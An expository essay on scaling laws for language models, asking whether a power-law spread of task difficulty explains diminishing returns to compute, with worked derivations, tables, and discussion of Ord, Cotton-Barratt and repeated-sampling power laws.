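# Does a power-law spread of task difficulty explain diminishing returns to compute?

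## Scaling laws, diminishing returns and three meanings of difficulty

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, improve when developers use more computing power on them. Since 2020 researchers have measured that improvement closely enough to forecast it. They have also found that each further gain of the same size requires much more computing power than the one before. The reason is still an open question.

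One proposed explanation attributes diminishing returns to the tasks rather than the models. It assumes that task difficulty spans many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and that tasks become steadily rarer as difficulty increases. Each multiplication of computing power would then bring only a limited share of additional tasks within reach. Whether this spread accounts for diminishing returns, or they would appear without it, depends largely on what "difficulty" means, and researchers use the word for at least three different quantities.

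### Compute, loss and straight lines

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. The developer uses training compute once, to set the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Each query to the finished model then uses inference compute.

A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text. Its loss is the average error of those predictions. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) gives the usual estimate of training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

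A scaling law is a fitted formula that links loss to such a resource. The standard form is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−b)

Here L∞ is the floor, the loss no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. The other term is the reducible loss; A sets its size, and b is the scaling exponent.

Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms turns the formula into log(L − L∞) = log A − b · log C, a straight line with slope −b. Equal distances on log-log axes represent equal multiples, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, 10^(−b), which is 0.89 when b = 0.05. A tiny exponent gives just as straight a line as a large one, and a plotting program that stretches the axes to fill the page will draw both from corner to corner, so readers need the numbers on the axes to tell them apart.

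The power law holds over a limited range. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write that as training data grow, error first stays on a plateau where the model does little better than a best guess, then falls as a power law, and finally levels off at a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, accordingly presents the law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between regimes.

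It also describes only the best runs. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. At each size, they varied how many configurations of hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate) they tried. No law was visible with 4 or 16 configurations. A rough one appeared with 64, and it was accurate only with 256.

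Loss depends separately on parameters (N) and data (D), and Lu writes the fuller law as L(N, D) = L∞ + F · N^(−p) + G · D^(−q). A developer who splits a fixed compute budget optimally between the two gets a compute exponent of b = pq/(p + q), which is smaller than either p or q. If both were 0.3, b would be 0.15. Compute exponents are so small partly because the same budget has to cover both parameters and data.

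### How steeply returns diminish

Returns diminish when one more unit of compute brings a smaller gain than the previous unit did. Under the power law above, the gain per extra unit is b · A · C^(−b−1), which shrinks for every positive b. Diminishing returns by themselves are therefore unremarkable, and even very efficient methods have them. Take an invented system that fails 80% of its tasks at one unit of compute, and let it improve in three different ways:

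| Compute (units) | Power law: failures halve with each tenfold increase | Logarithmic: failures drop 20 points with each tenfold increase | Exponential: failures halve with each extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 20% | 40% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 20% | practically 0 |

The gain per extra unit of compute falls in every column. In the power-law column, it averages 4.4 points per unit between 1 and 10 units, and 0.011 points between 100 and 1,000. The columns differ in how much more compute further progress requires. Under exponential improvement, each halving of the failures requires adding a fixed amount of compute, while under a power law it requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor. Under logarithmic improvement, multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds only a fixed number of points.

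Over a modest range, a power law with a small exponent is hard to tell from a logarithm. At b = 0.05, a hundredfold increase in compute leaves 79.4% of the reducible loss, and the logarithmic approximation gives 77.0%. "Exponential progress" in AI usually refers to progress over calendar time, not compute. If compute quadruples every year, a power law in compute becomes an exponential in time, but at b = 0.05 the reducible loss falls by only about 7% a year.

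### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord finds the published exponents unimpressive. His paper *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), published by Forethought, starts from OpenAI's 2020 paper on language models, which put the compute exponent at 0.050. If accuracy means one divided by loss, the required compute rises as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss, from 6 to 3 on OpenAI's chart, takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord added that the next halving would need another factor of a million, and that with the one after that "probably it's game over". The required data rises as the 11th power of accuracy, and the number of parameters as the 13th. Ord points out that polynomial resource requirements in computer science rarely have powers above 3, and that a problem whose requirements grew this fast would rarely count as tractable.

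He makes a similar complaint about benchmark scores. OpenAI's chart for its o1 model shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a straight line, but compute is on a logarithmic axis, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The visible improvements from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the previous model.

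Ord reads DeepMind's later "Chinchilla" results as worse still, because their curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line. That inference is weaker, because any power law with a floor bends this way until one subtracts the floor, which is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Even after this correction, reducing the loss takes far more compute. Zhao and Ren derive that halving the reducible part multiplies compute by 2^(1/b), where b is the scaling exponent. For the exponent of 0.063 that Lu uses in an illustration, that is a factor of about 60,000.

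Paradoxically, these same laws persuaded the leading laboratories to bet on scale. Ord explains this by arguing that they had a lot of room to spend more, and that the potential reward could justify spending even at very poor returns. Progress can look impressive over time even when it is poor relative to the resources used.

The obvious reply is that people buy language models to do tasks, not for their loss. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this reply. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, and any mistake makes the whole task fail, then it succeeds half the time on tasks of about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer.

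They also ran an experiment in which models had to look up numbers in a supplied table and keep a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but the larger ones kept the total correct for many more turns. The gains from size did not visibly flatten, although there were at most four sizes per model family and the researchers declined to fit a law.

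This helps less against Ord than the title suggests. When accuracy per step is near perfect, task length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error per step. If that error falls with compute C as C^(−b), task length grows as C^b, and at b = 0.05 doubling it takes the same millionfold increase in compute. The reply works only if step errors fall much faster with compute than loss does. They may, since no law ties the two exponents together, but compounding alone does not show that they do.

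The evidence on how loss relates to capability is better. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if their training data are the same. So loss ranks such models well. But capability need not rise smoothly as loss falls, and earlier work by Lourie found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. An ability is called emergent if smaller models perform near chance on it, larger models have it, and nobody predicted this by extrapolation. Researchers disagree about whether such jumps reflect changes in the models or result from how people score them.

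Ord grants that real-world impact may scale much better than the quality metrics do. A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* asked whether the value of better models might rise exponentially along with their cost. Under the simplest assumption, a constant hourly wage, a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, so its value would not keep up if compute costs more than doubled. The participant found that assumption implausible but had no data to support an alternative.

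### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Everything so far concerns movement along a curve as compute grows and methods stay the same. Better methods shift the curve. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, defines software progress as the reduction in training compute needed for a given capability, whether the reduction comes from algorithms or data. It gives a best guess of a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Epoch AI's separate statistical analysis of benchmark scores gives about 6.

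In Ord's view, such gains change little because they lower the constant in front of the power law and leave the exponent alone. At b = 0.05, a tenfold efficiency gain cuts the reducible loss by 11%, and the next halving still takes a million times more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether exponents stay the same. They trained small models of several designs and compared how steeply loss fell with compute. Undoing four post-2017 refinements to the transformer, the design behind current language models, left the slope almost unchanged. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM, the older design it displaced, made the slope clearly shallower. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

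So algorithms have changed the exponent at least once. The largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, so any projection to modern training runs is a long extrapolation. The finding also supports Ord's critics less than it seems to, because the exponents he objects to come from transformers and already include the improvement.

Together, these shifts lower the prices users pay. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Costs fall by 66% a quarter just after a score is first reached and by 32% a quarter two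 years later, perhaps because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports a slower decline on FrontierMath, a benchmark of harder mathematics, where a score of roughly 27% became about three times cheaper in eight months.

These figures are for a fixed score. They don't measure how much more the next ten points cost at a given time, which is what diminishing returns concern. Shifts still keep progress going. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* combines a threefold yearly gain from algorithms with a 1.4-fold yearly gain from hardware, so effective compute grows tenfold every 1.6 years on a flat budget. At b = 0.05, halving the reducible loss would then take a little under ten years.

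### Three things called difficulty

A spread of task difficulty can explain diminishing returns only if each task has a compute threshold, the amount of compute at which models go from mostly failing the task to mostly solving it, and these thresholds vary widely. Researchers explain what makes a threshold high in three ways.

A skill may be difficult because it seldom comes up in the training data. In Zhao and Ren's model, a feature that occurs in a random training example with probability q has a chance of 1 − (1 − q)^D of appearing at least once in D independent examples. This chance becomes large around D = 1/q, so a feature that occurs once in a million examples takes about a million examples to learn. The model assumes that one occurrence is enough, which is optimistic. On this version of the explanation, models trained with more compute learn rarer and rarer skills, and the returns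 depend on how quickly the frequencies of skills fall off in human text.

A problem may instead be difficult because a single attempt rarely succeeds. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The arithmetic is the same, with attempts in place of training examples, but the resource is now inference compute and the model learns nothing new. The returns to more attempts depend on how many problems have a very small p. The attempts are useful only if someone or something can recognise the right answer among them. Repeated attempts are also not always independent. For example, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) counts a task as solved if any of the first k submissions is correct, but those submissions follow one another within a single run.

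Difficulty can also mean the ability a benchmark question demands. Epoch AI's analysis of around 40 benchmarks and 200 models gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, using a method related to the item response models that examiners use for human tests. A model's score rises along an S-curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. This kind of difficulty isn't measured in compute, so using its spread to explain diminishing returns requires a separate account of how ability grows with compute. The spread also depends partly on human choices, because people write benchmarks to distinguish between the models they currently have.

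A task can be hard in one of these senses and easy in another. The name of an obscure Victorian bridge engineer rarely appears in text, but a model that has learned it may give it correctly every time. The digits and rules of long multiplication are common in the training data, yet a model can still fail at it in a single attempt without written working. So even if a spread of success rates fits the results of repeated attempts well, that wouldn't show whether loss falls during training because models learn rare skills late.

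## From a spread of difficulty to a curve of returns

All three kinds of difficulty lead to the same algebra once each task has a compute threshold. Suppose a model fails a task whenever its training compute C is below the task's threshold T, and succeeds whenever C is above it. The share of tasks the model still fails is then

U(C) = the share of tasks with T > C

As compute grows, U drops suddenly if the thresholds lie close together and slowly if they lie far apart. Any curve that falls steadily from 100% towards zero corresponds to some spread of thresholds, so a good fit is weak evidence for this model. The model explains the curve only if somebody measures the thresholds separately or has a reason to expect a particular spread.

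### Three spreads of difficulty

Under a power-law spread, the unsolved share at compute C is U(C) = (C/C₀)^(−κ), where C₀ is the threshold of the easiest tasks and κ (kappa) is the tail exponent. As with loss, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/κ) times the compute. That is a factor of 4 at κ = 0.5 and 2^20, or about a million, at κ = 0.05. Each doubling of compute solves 29% of the remaining tasks at κ = 0.5 and 3.4% at κ = 0.05.

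An exponent as small as 0.05 implies an enormous range of difficulty. A tenth of the tasks would have thresholds below about 8 times C₀, and another tenth above 10^20 times C₀. If the easiest tasks needed the 1.2 × 10^20 operations used to train a small language model, the hardest tenth would need more than 10^40. Nobody can check that figure, but a curve that covers six orders of magnitude of compute only constrains the thresholds within that range, so a defender of the explanation doesn't have to accept it.

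A log-uniform spread puts the same number of thresholds into every order of magnitude between a lowest value a and a highest value b. The share of tasks solved with compute C is then ln(C/a)/ln(b/a), so returns are logarithmic. The density of thresholds falls as T^(−1), which is the κ = 0 limit of the power law's T^(−1−κ). This spread needs an upper limit because equal numbers of tasks in an endless series of orders of magnitude would add up to infinitely many tasks.

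In a lognormal spread, the logarithms of the thresholds follow a bell curve. One would expect this if many independent factors multiplied together to make a task hard. The share of tasks solved then follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute adds more to that share than the last until compute reaches the median threshold, and less after that.

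The table gives the unsolved share under one example of each, all with a median threshold of about a million units.

| Compute (units) | Power law, κ = 0.05 | Log-uniform from 1 to 10^12 | Lognormal, standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 10^3 | 71% | 75% | 84% |
| 10^6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10^9 | 35% | 25% | 16% |
| 10^12 | 25% | 0% | 2% |

Over the whole range the three are easy to tell apart. Between 10^5 and 10^7 units they differ in steepness, but none deviates by as much as half a percentage point from a straight line against log compute. A benchmark score that rises in a straight line over a hundredfold increase in compute is therefore compatible with all three. On log-log axes the lognormal bends steadily downwards. Its local exponent is 0.12 at the median and 0.34 two standard deviations above it, so a power law fitted to the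 early part would underestimate later gains.

### Gradual transitions

Real tasks don't switch from never to always. As compute grows, a model may succeed on a given task 10% of the time, then half the time, then nearly always. Write x for the logarithm of compute, τ for the logarithm of a task's threshold (now the point of 50% success), and F(x − τ) for the chance of success, where F is an S-curve with the same shape for every task. If p(τ) is the density of thresholds, the average success rate is

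S(x) = ∫ p(τ) · F(x − τ) dτ

This is a convolution: it places a copy of the S-curve at every threshold and averages the copies, with more weight where there are more tasks. It also gives a simple rule for how wide the average curve is. Since F rises from 0 to 1, it is the cumulative distribution of some random quantity ε. The average success rate at x is then the probability that τ + ε is below x, for a task picked at random. Variances of independent quantities add, so

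(width of the average curve)² = (spread of thresholds)² + (width of one task's transition)²

with each width expressed as a standard deviation on the log-compute axis. If the transitions are symmetric but some tasks have wider ones than others, the average of their squared widths takes the place of the last term.

The width of the average curve depends on how widely the thresholds are spread and how gradual each task's transition is. These two widths add as squares, so the larger one dominates. If a task's odds of success are proportional to compute, going from 10% to 90% success takes 81 times the compute, and the transition has a standard deviation of 0.79 orders of magnitude. With thresholds spread over 3 orders, the average curve has a width of 3.10, close to the 3.00 given by the sharp-threshold model, which treats every task as a switch. If the thresholds were spread over only 0.3 orders,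 the width would be 0.84, nearly all of it from the individual transitions.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, use the same convolution for language-model training. They treat the rate at which loss falls as the spread of learning times convolved with one shared pulse of learning. Their axis is linear in training steps, so a pulse 1,000 steps wide is broad in logarithmic terms around step 1,000 but very abrupt around step 100,000. In a control experiment, they trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, with equal numbers of each. The model learned the short expressions before the long ones, and its average loss fell smoothly, but nearly in a straight line with training steps and without a clear power law. Average loss can therefore fall smoothly without a power-law spread.

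### The smaller exponent sets the tail

The width rule describes the bulk of the curve. The last failures need a separate calculation. Suppose that above its threshold a task's failure rate doesn't drop to zero but falls as (C/T)^(−β), and that thresholds follow a power law with exponent κ starting at C₀ = 1. The model now fails for two reasons: some tasks are still out of reach, and it does some of the others unreliably. Adding the two gives

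U(C) = (β · C^(−κ) − κ · C^(−β)) / (β − κ)

As compute grows, the term with the larger exponent becomes negligible. With κ = 0.05 and β = 0.5, the failure rate approaches 1.11 · C^(−0.05), only 11% above what sharp thresholds would give. With β = 0.02 and the same spread, it would fall as C^(−0.02), and the spread would no longer determine the long-run rate of decline. If the two exponents are equal, the formula becomes C^(−κ) · (1 + κ · ln C), a power law with a slowly growing correction.

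*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) reaches the same rule through a model of learning. The model has infinitely many small classification problems, and the k-th appears in the data with frequency proportional to k^(−ν), as in theories where models learn skills in order of frequency. A separate classifier learns each problem, and its error eventually falls as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of examples it has seen. After t examples in total, problems that have rarely appeared contribute an error of about t^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/ν. The total error falls as t^(−min(1/3, c)), with an extra logarithmic factor when 1/3 and c are equal. At ν = 1.25, c is 0.2, so the total error falls with an exponent of 0.2 even though each well-trained classifier improves with an exponent of 1/3. The paper presents this as a scaling argument, not a theorem,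 and it depends on the classifiers sharing nothing with one another.

### When the average is smooth and when it is abrupt

By the width rule, an average curve is abrupt only if both the thresholds lie close together and each task's transition is narrow.

"Close together" means close relative to the gap between the models being compared. If the slope of the average curve is roughly bell-shaped, success rises from 10% to 90% over about 2.6 standard deviations. With a total width of 0.3 orders of magnitude, that rise takes about a sixfold increase in compute. Compute grew roughly 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so the whole rise could happen between two generations. With a width of 3 orders of magnitude, compute has to grow by a factor of about 50 million.

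A wide spread also needs enough tasks for the average score to rise smoothly. With ten switch-like tasks, the average rises in ten-point steps however far apart their thresholds are. Thresholds can also cluster within a wide spread. If half the tasks depend on one sub-skill, for example, their thresholds would coincide, and the average would jump when a model acquired that skill, with slow progress before and after.

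### Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns

The log-uniform case has also come up outside machine learning. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was studying how to prioritise research, argued that returns to effort tend to be logarithmic over a reasonable range in areas with many disparate problems. He was thinking mainly of research fields, but also of lobbying and industrial innovation.

His argument rests on several assumptions. The problems are one-off and not too similar. Their difficulties spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, and a problem's difficulty has little to do with the benefit of solving it. No single problem accounts for most of the total benefit, because if one did, solving it would produce a jump in the total.

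Suppose people solve the easiest problems first. Each order of magnitude of difficulty contains about the same number of problems, so solving all the problems in one yields about the same benefit as solving those in the one before, but takes ten times the resources. Every doubling of total resources therefore yields roughly the same gain.

People don't usually know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also considered two extremes. With perfect knowledge, people would take problems in order of benefit per unit of cost. That ratio also spans several orders of magnitude, so the same argument applies. With no knowledge, they would split their resources equally among all the problems and work on them at the same time. The easy problems would still be solved first, but some of the effort would go into problems that nobody will solve for a long time.

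He illustrated the parallel case with 100 equally valuable problems, the first of difficulty 1 and each 5% harder than the one before, so the hardest has difficulty 125. Solving them all takes 2,610 units of effort. He gives 2,484, which leaves out the last problem. The parallel column below gives his figures, and the easiest-first column comes from adding up the difficulties in order.

| Effort spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
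|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

If returns were exactly logarithmic, an extra unit of effort at 1,000 would be worth a fifth of what it was worth at 200. In the parallel case it is worth about a quarter. Between 1,000 and 2,000, its value would halve under logarithmic returns but falls only by a factor of 1.4, because the budget is split among fewer and fewer open problems. With 200 problems instead of 100, which span more orders of magnitude, the factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this distortion is mostly an artefact, since progress in a field usually opens up new questions.

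The law is an approximation for the middle of a field's development, and Cotton-Barratt said it can break down near the beginning or end. In a companion essay, *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), he looked for the pattern in data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves, quality of life and the history of research.

A second argument for logarithmic returns, easily confused with this one, concerns a single problem of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt assumed that such a problem is solved once effort reaches a sharp threshold, and treated the spread as uncertainty about where that threshold lies. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude up to y, and z units of effort have failed, the chance that the next unit succeeds is 1/(z · ln(y/z)). If beliefs about the threshold follow a power law instead, the chance is κ/z. In both cases, the expected return per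 unit falls roughly in inverse proportion to the effort already made, although the actual outcome will be a single jump.

That version is weaker when people know something about the problem. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior" and gave the COVID vaccine as a counterexample. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have produced and distributed a vaccine, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have. Not knowing one problem's threshold doesn't make the actual returns on that problem smooth, so explaining a smooth benchmark average requires the argument about many problems.

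The same essay cites as supporting evidence that mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. If the percentage refers to conjectures still open, this is evidence for a power law rather than a logarithm. For example, if mathematicians settle 1% of open conjectures a year and total effort grows by 4% a year, the unsolved share falls as effort to the power −0.26. Over a few doublings of effort, though, a power law and a logarithm would look much alike.

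### Paying per problem and paying once

In Cotton-Barratt's model, researchers spend resources on each problem separately, but a single training run improves an AI system on all tasks at once. In the threshold model, one run with compute C is enough to learn every task with a threshold below C.

Under a log-uniform spread, both ways of paying give logarithmic returns. Under a power law with κ below 1 they give different exponents. Solving everything up to difficulty T separately, easiest first, costs

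κ/(1 − κ) · (T^(1−κ) − 1)

per task in the collection. That total grows as T^(1−κ), while the unsolved share falls as T^(−κ). In terms of total effort E, the unsolved share therefore falls as E^(−κ/(1−κ)), compared with C^(−κ) for shared compute.

The exponent is larger when each task requires separate effort, even though sharing compute usually takes less in total. With 10,000 tasks and κ = 0.5, reducing the unsolved share to 1% means reaching a difficulty of 10,000, which takes 10,000 units of shared compute or 990,000 units of separate effort. Reducing it to 0.1% means reaching a difficulty of a million. Shared compute rises a hundredfold, to a million units, while separate effort rises about tenfold, to 10 million. Sharing still takes less compute, but its advantage shrinks because each further run is shared among fewer unsolved tasks.

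The distinction hardly matters for exponents as small as those of language-model loss. At κ = 0.05 the two exponents are 0.053 and 0.05, so halving the unsolved share takes 2^19 times the resources instead of 2^20. The distinction matters more for inference compute, where each query runs separately and a user can stop once a problem is solved. With separate effort, the unsolved share falls exponentially at κ = 1, and above 1 a finite budget per task is enough to solve everything. Working on the tasks in parallel, without knowing which are easy, does not change the exponent but multiplies the resources needed by about 1/κ.

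### When harder tasks are worth more

So far every task has counted equally. Cotton-Barratt had to assume that difficulty and benefit are unrelated, but the best hope for large returns from scaling is that the tasks still out of reach are the valuable ones.

Suppose a task with threshold T is worth T^γ. With a power-law spread starting at C₀ = 1, the value of the tasks that a model with compute C can do, averaged over the whole collection, is

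V(C) = κ/(γ − κ) · (C^(γ−κ) − 1)

If γ is smaller than κ, total value has a ceiling, and the gap to that ceiling shrinks as C^(−(κ−γ)). The gap shrinks more slowly than the unsolved share of tasks because the unsolved tasks are the more valuable ones. If γ equals κ, value grows with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling. If γ is larger than κ, value grows as a power of compute. For example, with κ = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, value eventually grows as C^0.45, so doubling the value takes about 4.7 times the compute. Halving the unsolved share would still take a million times the compute.

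So a tiny tail exponent doesn't by itself make scaling a poor investment. Returns still diminish unless γ is at least 1 + κ, meaning a task that needs ten times the compute is worth more than ten times as much. If the easiest discoveries are the most valuable, as Cotton-Barratt says they sometimes are, γ is negative and most of the value comes early.

### Different spreads, the same curve

All of these derivations start from a spread of difficulty and derive a curve of returns. Researchers usually have the curve and want to infer the spread, but the curve alone doesn't determine it.

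The formula with κ and β shows this most clearly, because swapping the two exponents leaves it unchanged. If κ is 0.05 and β is 0.5, difficulties range over dozens of orders of magnitude, and a model improves fairly quickly on each task once the task is within reach. If κ is 0.5 and β is 0.05, the tasks are much closer in difficulty, and a model improves extremely slowly on each one. The average failure rate is the same in both cases at every level of compute, but only the first case supports the claim that a spread of difficulty causes diminishing returns.

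Psychologists met this problem long before machine learning researchers did. Average learning curves often look like power laws, and for decades many psychologists thought that individuals learned this way too. Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, assumed that each student's error rate falls exponentially with study time t, as e^(−μt), and that the rate μ differs between students. If the rates follow a gamma distribution (a flexible, skewed bell shape) with shape a and scale b, the average error is exactly (1 + bt)^(−a), which is a power law even though no individual follows one. The same algebra applies to repeated attempts at a problem if t counts attempts instead of study time.

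Murre and Chessa also showed that if every individual curve is known to be exponential, only a gamma distribution of learning rates produces exactly that average, so the spread could be inferred from a perfectly measured average curve. In practice, very different distributions can produce nearly the same average. Murre and Chessa chose examples of gamma, uniform and half-normal distributions for which the average quickly approaches 1/t and differs visibly only at the start. Late in learning, almost all remaining errors come from the slowest students, so the average depends almost entirely on how many learning rates are near zero.

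The missing information is in the individual curves. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes a reanalysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 40 data sets on skill learning, covering 475 people. An exponential fitted better in more than 80% of individual cases, while averaging favoured the power function. The paper's own experiment, on people's memory for a sense of balance, had a similar result. The power function's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's when each person's data were fitted separately, but the difference was negligible in a single fit to all 921 data points.

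AI agents, which use tools to work on tasks over many steps, provide a similar case. In *EdgeBench* (2026), researchers at ByteDance Seed gave five models at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, from software engineering to formal proofs. Progress on single tasks often stalled for long periods and then jumped suddenly, but the average score followed a smooth S-curve against the logarithm of working time. The curve explained at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's average score.

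The researchers derive this curve from a process in which solving some parts of a task helps to solve the others. To prove that the average keeps the same simple shape, they have to assume that the tasks' midpoints nearly coincide, which leaves almost no room for a spread of difficulty. They acknowledge that the law can fail if the midpoints are widely dispersed.

A lognormal spread of sharp thresholds predicts almost the same curve for the opposite reason. *EdgeBench* includes this curve in a comparison of fits and calls it log-probit. The log-probit curve has a typical error of 0.398 points on a 100-point scale, against 0.390 for the researchers' preferred curve. A straight line in log time, which a log-uniform spread would give across the whole period, does clearly worse at 0.717, though it has one parameter fewer. The averages therefore count against a log-uniform spread but can't distinguish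 a wide lognormal spread from no spread at all. That would require finding the midpoint of each task's own trajectory and measuring how far apart the midpoints are.

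## Repeated attempts: when the exponent follows exactly

Repeated attempts by a trained model test the threshold idea more cleanly than training does, because the shape of each problem's curve follows from arithmetic. Compute here means inference compute, spent on k independent attempts at each problem. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k.

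Whole benchmarks behave differently. In 2024 Brown and colleagues, in a paper called *Large Language Monkeys*, drew 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems. They found that pass@k, averaged over the problems, followed

−log(pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

This is a power law in k. When the success rate is close to 100%, its negative log nearly equals the failure rate (at 90% success, the two are 0.105 and 0.1), so the formula also implies that failure eventually falls as a power law. This needs explaining because the benchmark improves much more slowly than every problem in it.

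Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to the spread of success rates across problems. As with students who learn at different rates, the average is shaped by the slowest cases. After many attempts, most of the remaining failures come from the problems with the smallest p, where the failure rate falls exponentially but very slowly.

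### The theorem

Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt success rates across problems. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, failure falls as k^(−b) if and only if f(p) behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. If f(p) ≈ C · p^(b−1), then

failure at k ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

The failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k · f(p) over all p. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is at most a few times 1/k. Only the density near zero matters, so C · p^(b−1) can replace f(p). Substituting u = kp then gives C · k^(−b) times the integral of u^(b−1) · e^(−u), which equals Γ(b).

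The converse uses the same substitution. If failure falls as A · k^(−b), the integral of e^(−u) · f(u/k) must scale as k^(1−b). As k grows, the integral depends on values of f closer and closer to zero, and it keeps that scaling if f(p) ≈ (A/Γ(b)) · p^(b−1). The mild conditions matter here because the integral only fixes a weighted average of f, so a density that oscillated ever faster as p approached zero could produce the same curve. The theorem excludes such oscillations, as well as any share of problems with p exactly zero, which no number of attempts would solve.

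In the threshold model, a problem's threshold is about 1/p attempts, and b is the tail exponent κ. The chance that a given problem remains unsolved falls faster than any power law as attempts increase, so slow improvement on single problems can't obscure the effect of the spread in difficulty.

Suppose, for example, that the success rates follow a Beta(0.5, 1) distribution, whose density is 0.5 · p^(−0.5). The average success rate is one third. Here C = 0.5, b = 0.5 and Γ(0.5) = 1.77, so the failure rate is about 0.89/√k. The table compares this with a benchmark on which every problem has a success rate of exactly one third.

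| Attempts per problem | Failure, all problems at p = 1/3 | Failure, Beta(0.5, 1) spread | Approximation 0.886/√k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27.0% | 28.0% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 8.83% | 8.86% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.89% | 0.89% |

Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. At 100 attempts, roughly 85% of the failures come from the 10% of problems with a success rate below 1% on each attempt.

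Many spreads of success rates give no power law. A log-uniform spread must have a lowest success rate, and once the number of attempts exceeds roughly the inverse of that rate, failure falls exponentially. A lognormal spread gives no power law either, because its density falls to zero faster than any power of the success rate p as p approaches zero. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) includes a similar result for densities that fall to zero even faster. By contrast, any density with a finite, non-zero value at p = 0 gives a power law with an exponent of exactly 1.

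### Pythia on 128 mathematics problems

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on Brown's data for Pythia, a family of open language models, on 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The table lists four of the seven fitted exponents and the success rates that the fitted curves imply.

| Pythia model (parameters) | Exponent b | Implied pass@1 | Implied pass@10,000 |
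|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.194 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 410 million | 0.286 | 0.4% | 67% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.336 | 1.7% | 83% |
| 12 billion | 0.370 | 1.6% | 87% |

Returns to repeated attempts diminish much less steeply than returns to training. Halving the negative log of the success rate takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest, whereas Ord calculated that halving training loss takes a million times as much compute.

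The measured success rates fit a scaled Kumaraswamy distribution, a flexible curve similar to the Beta, with a power-law tail near zero. The scaling was necessary because the highest success rate on the benchmark was often only 0.01 or 0.1. The exponent calculated from the fitted distribution closely matched the slope of the pass@k curve.

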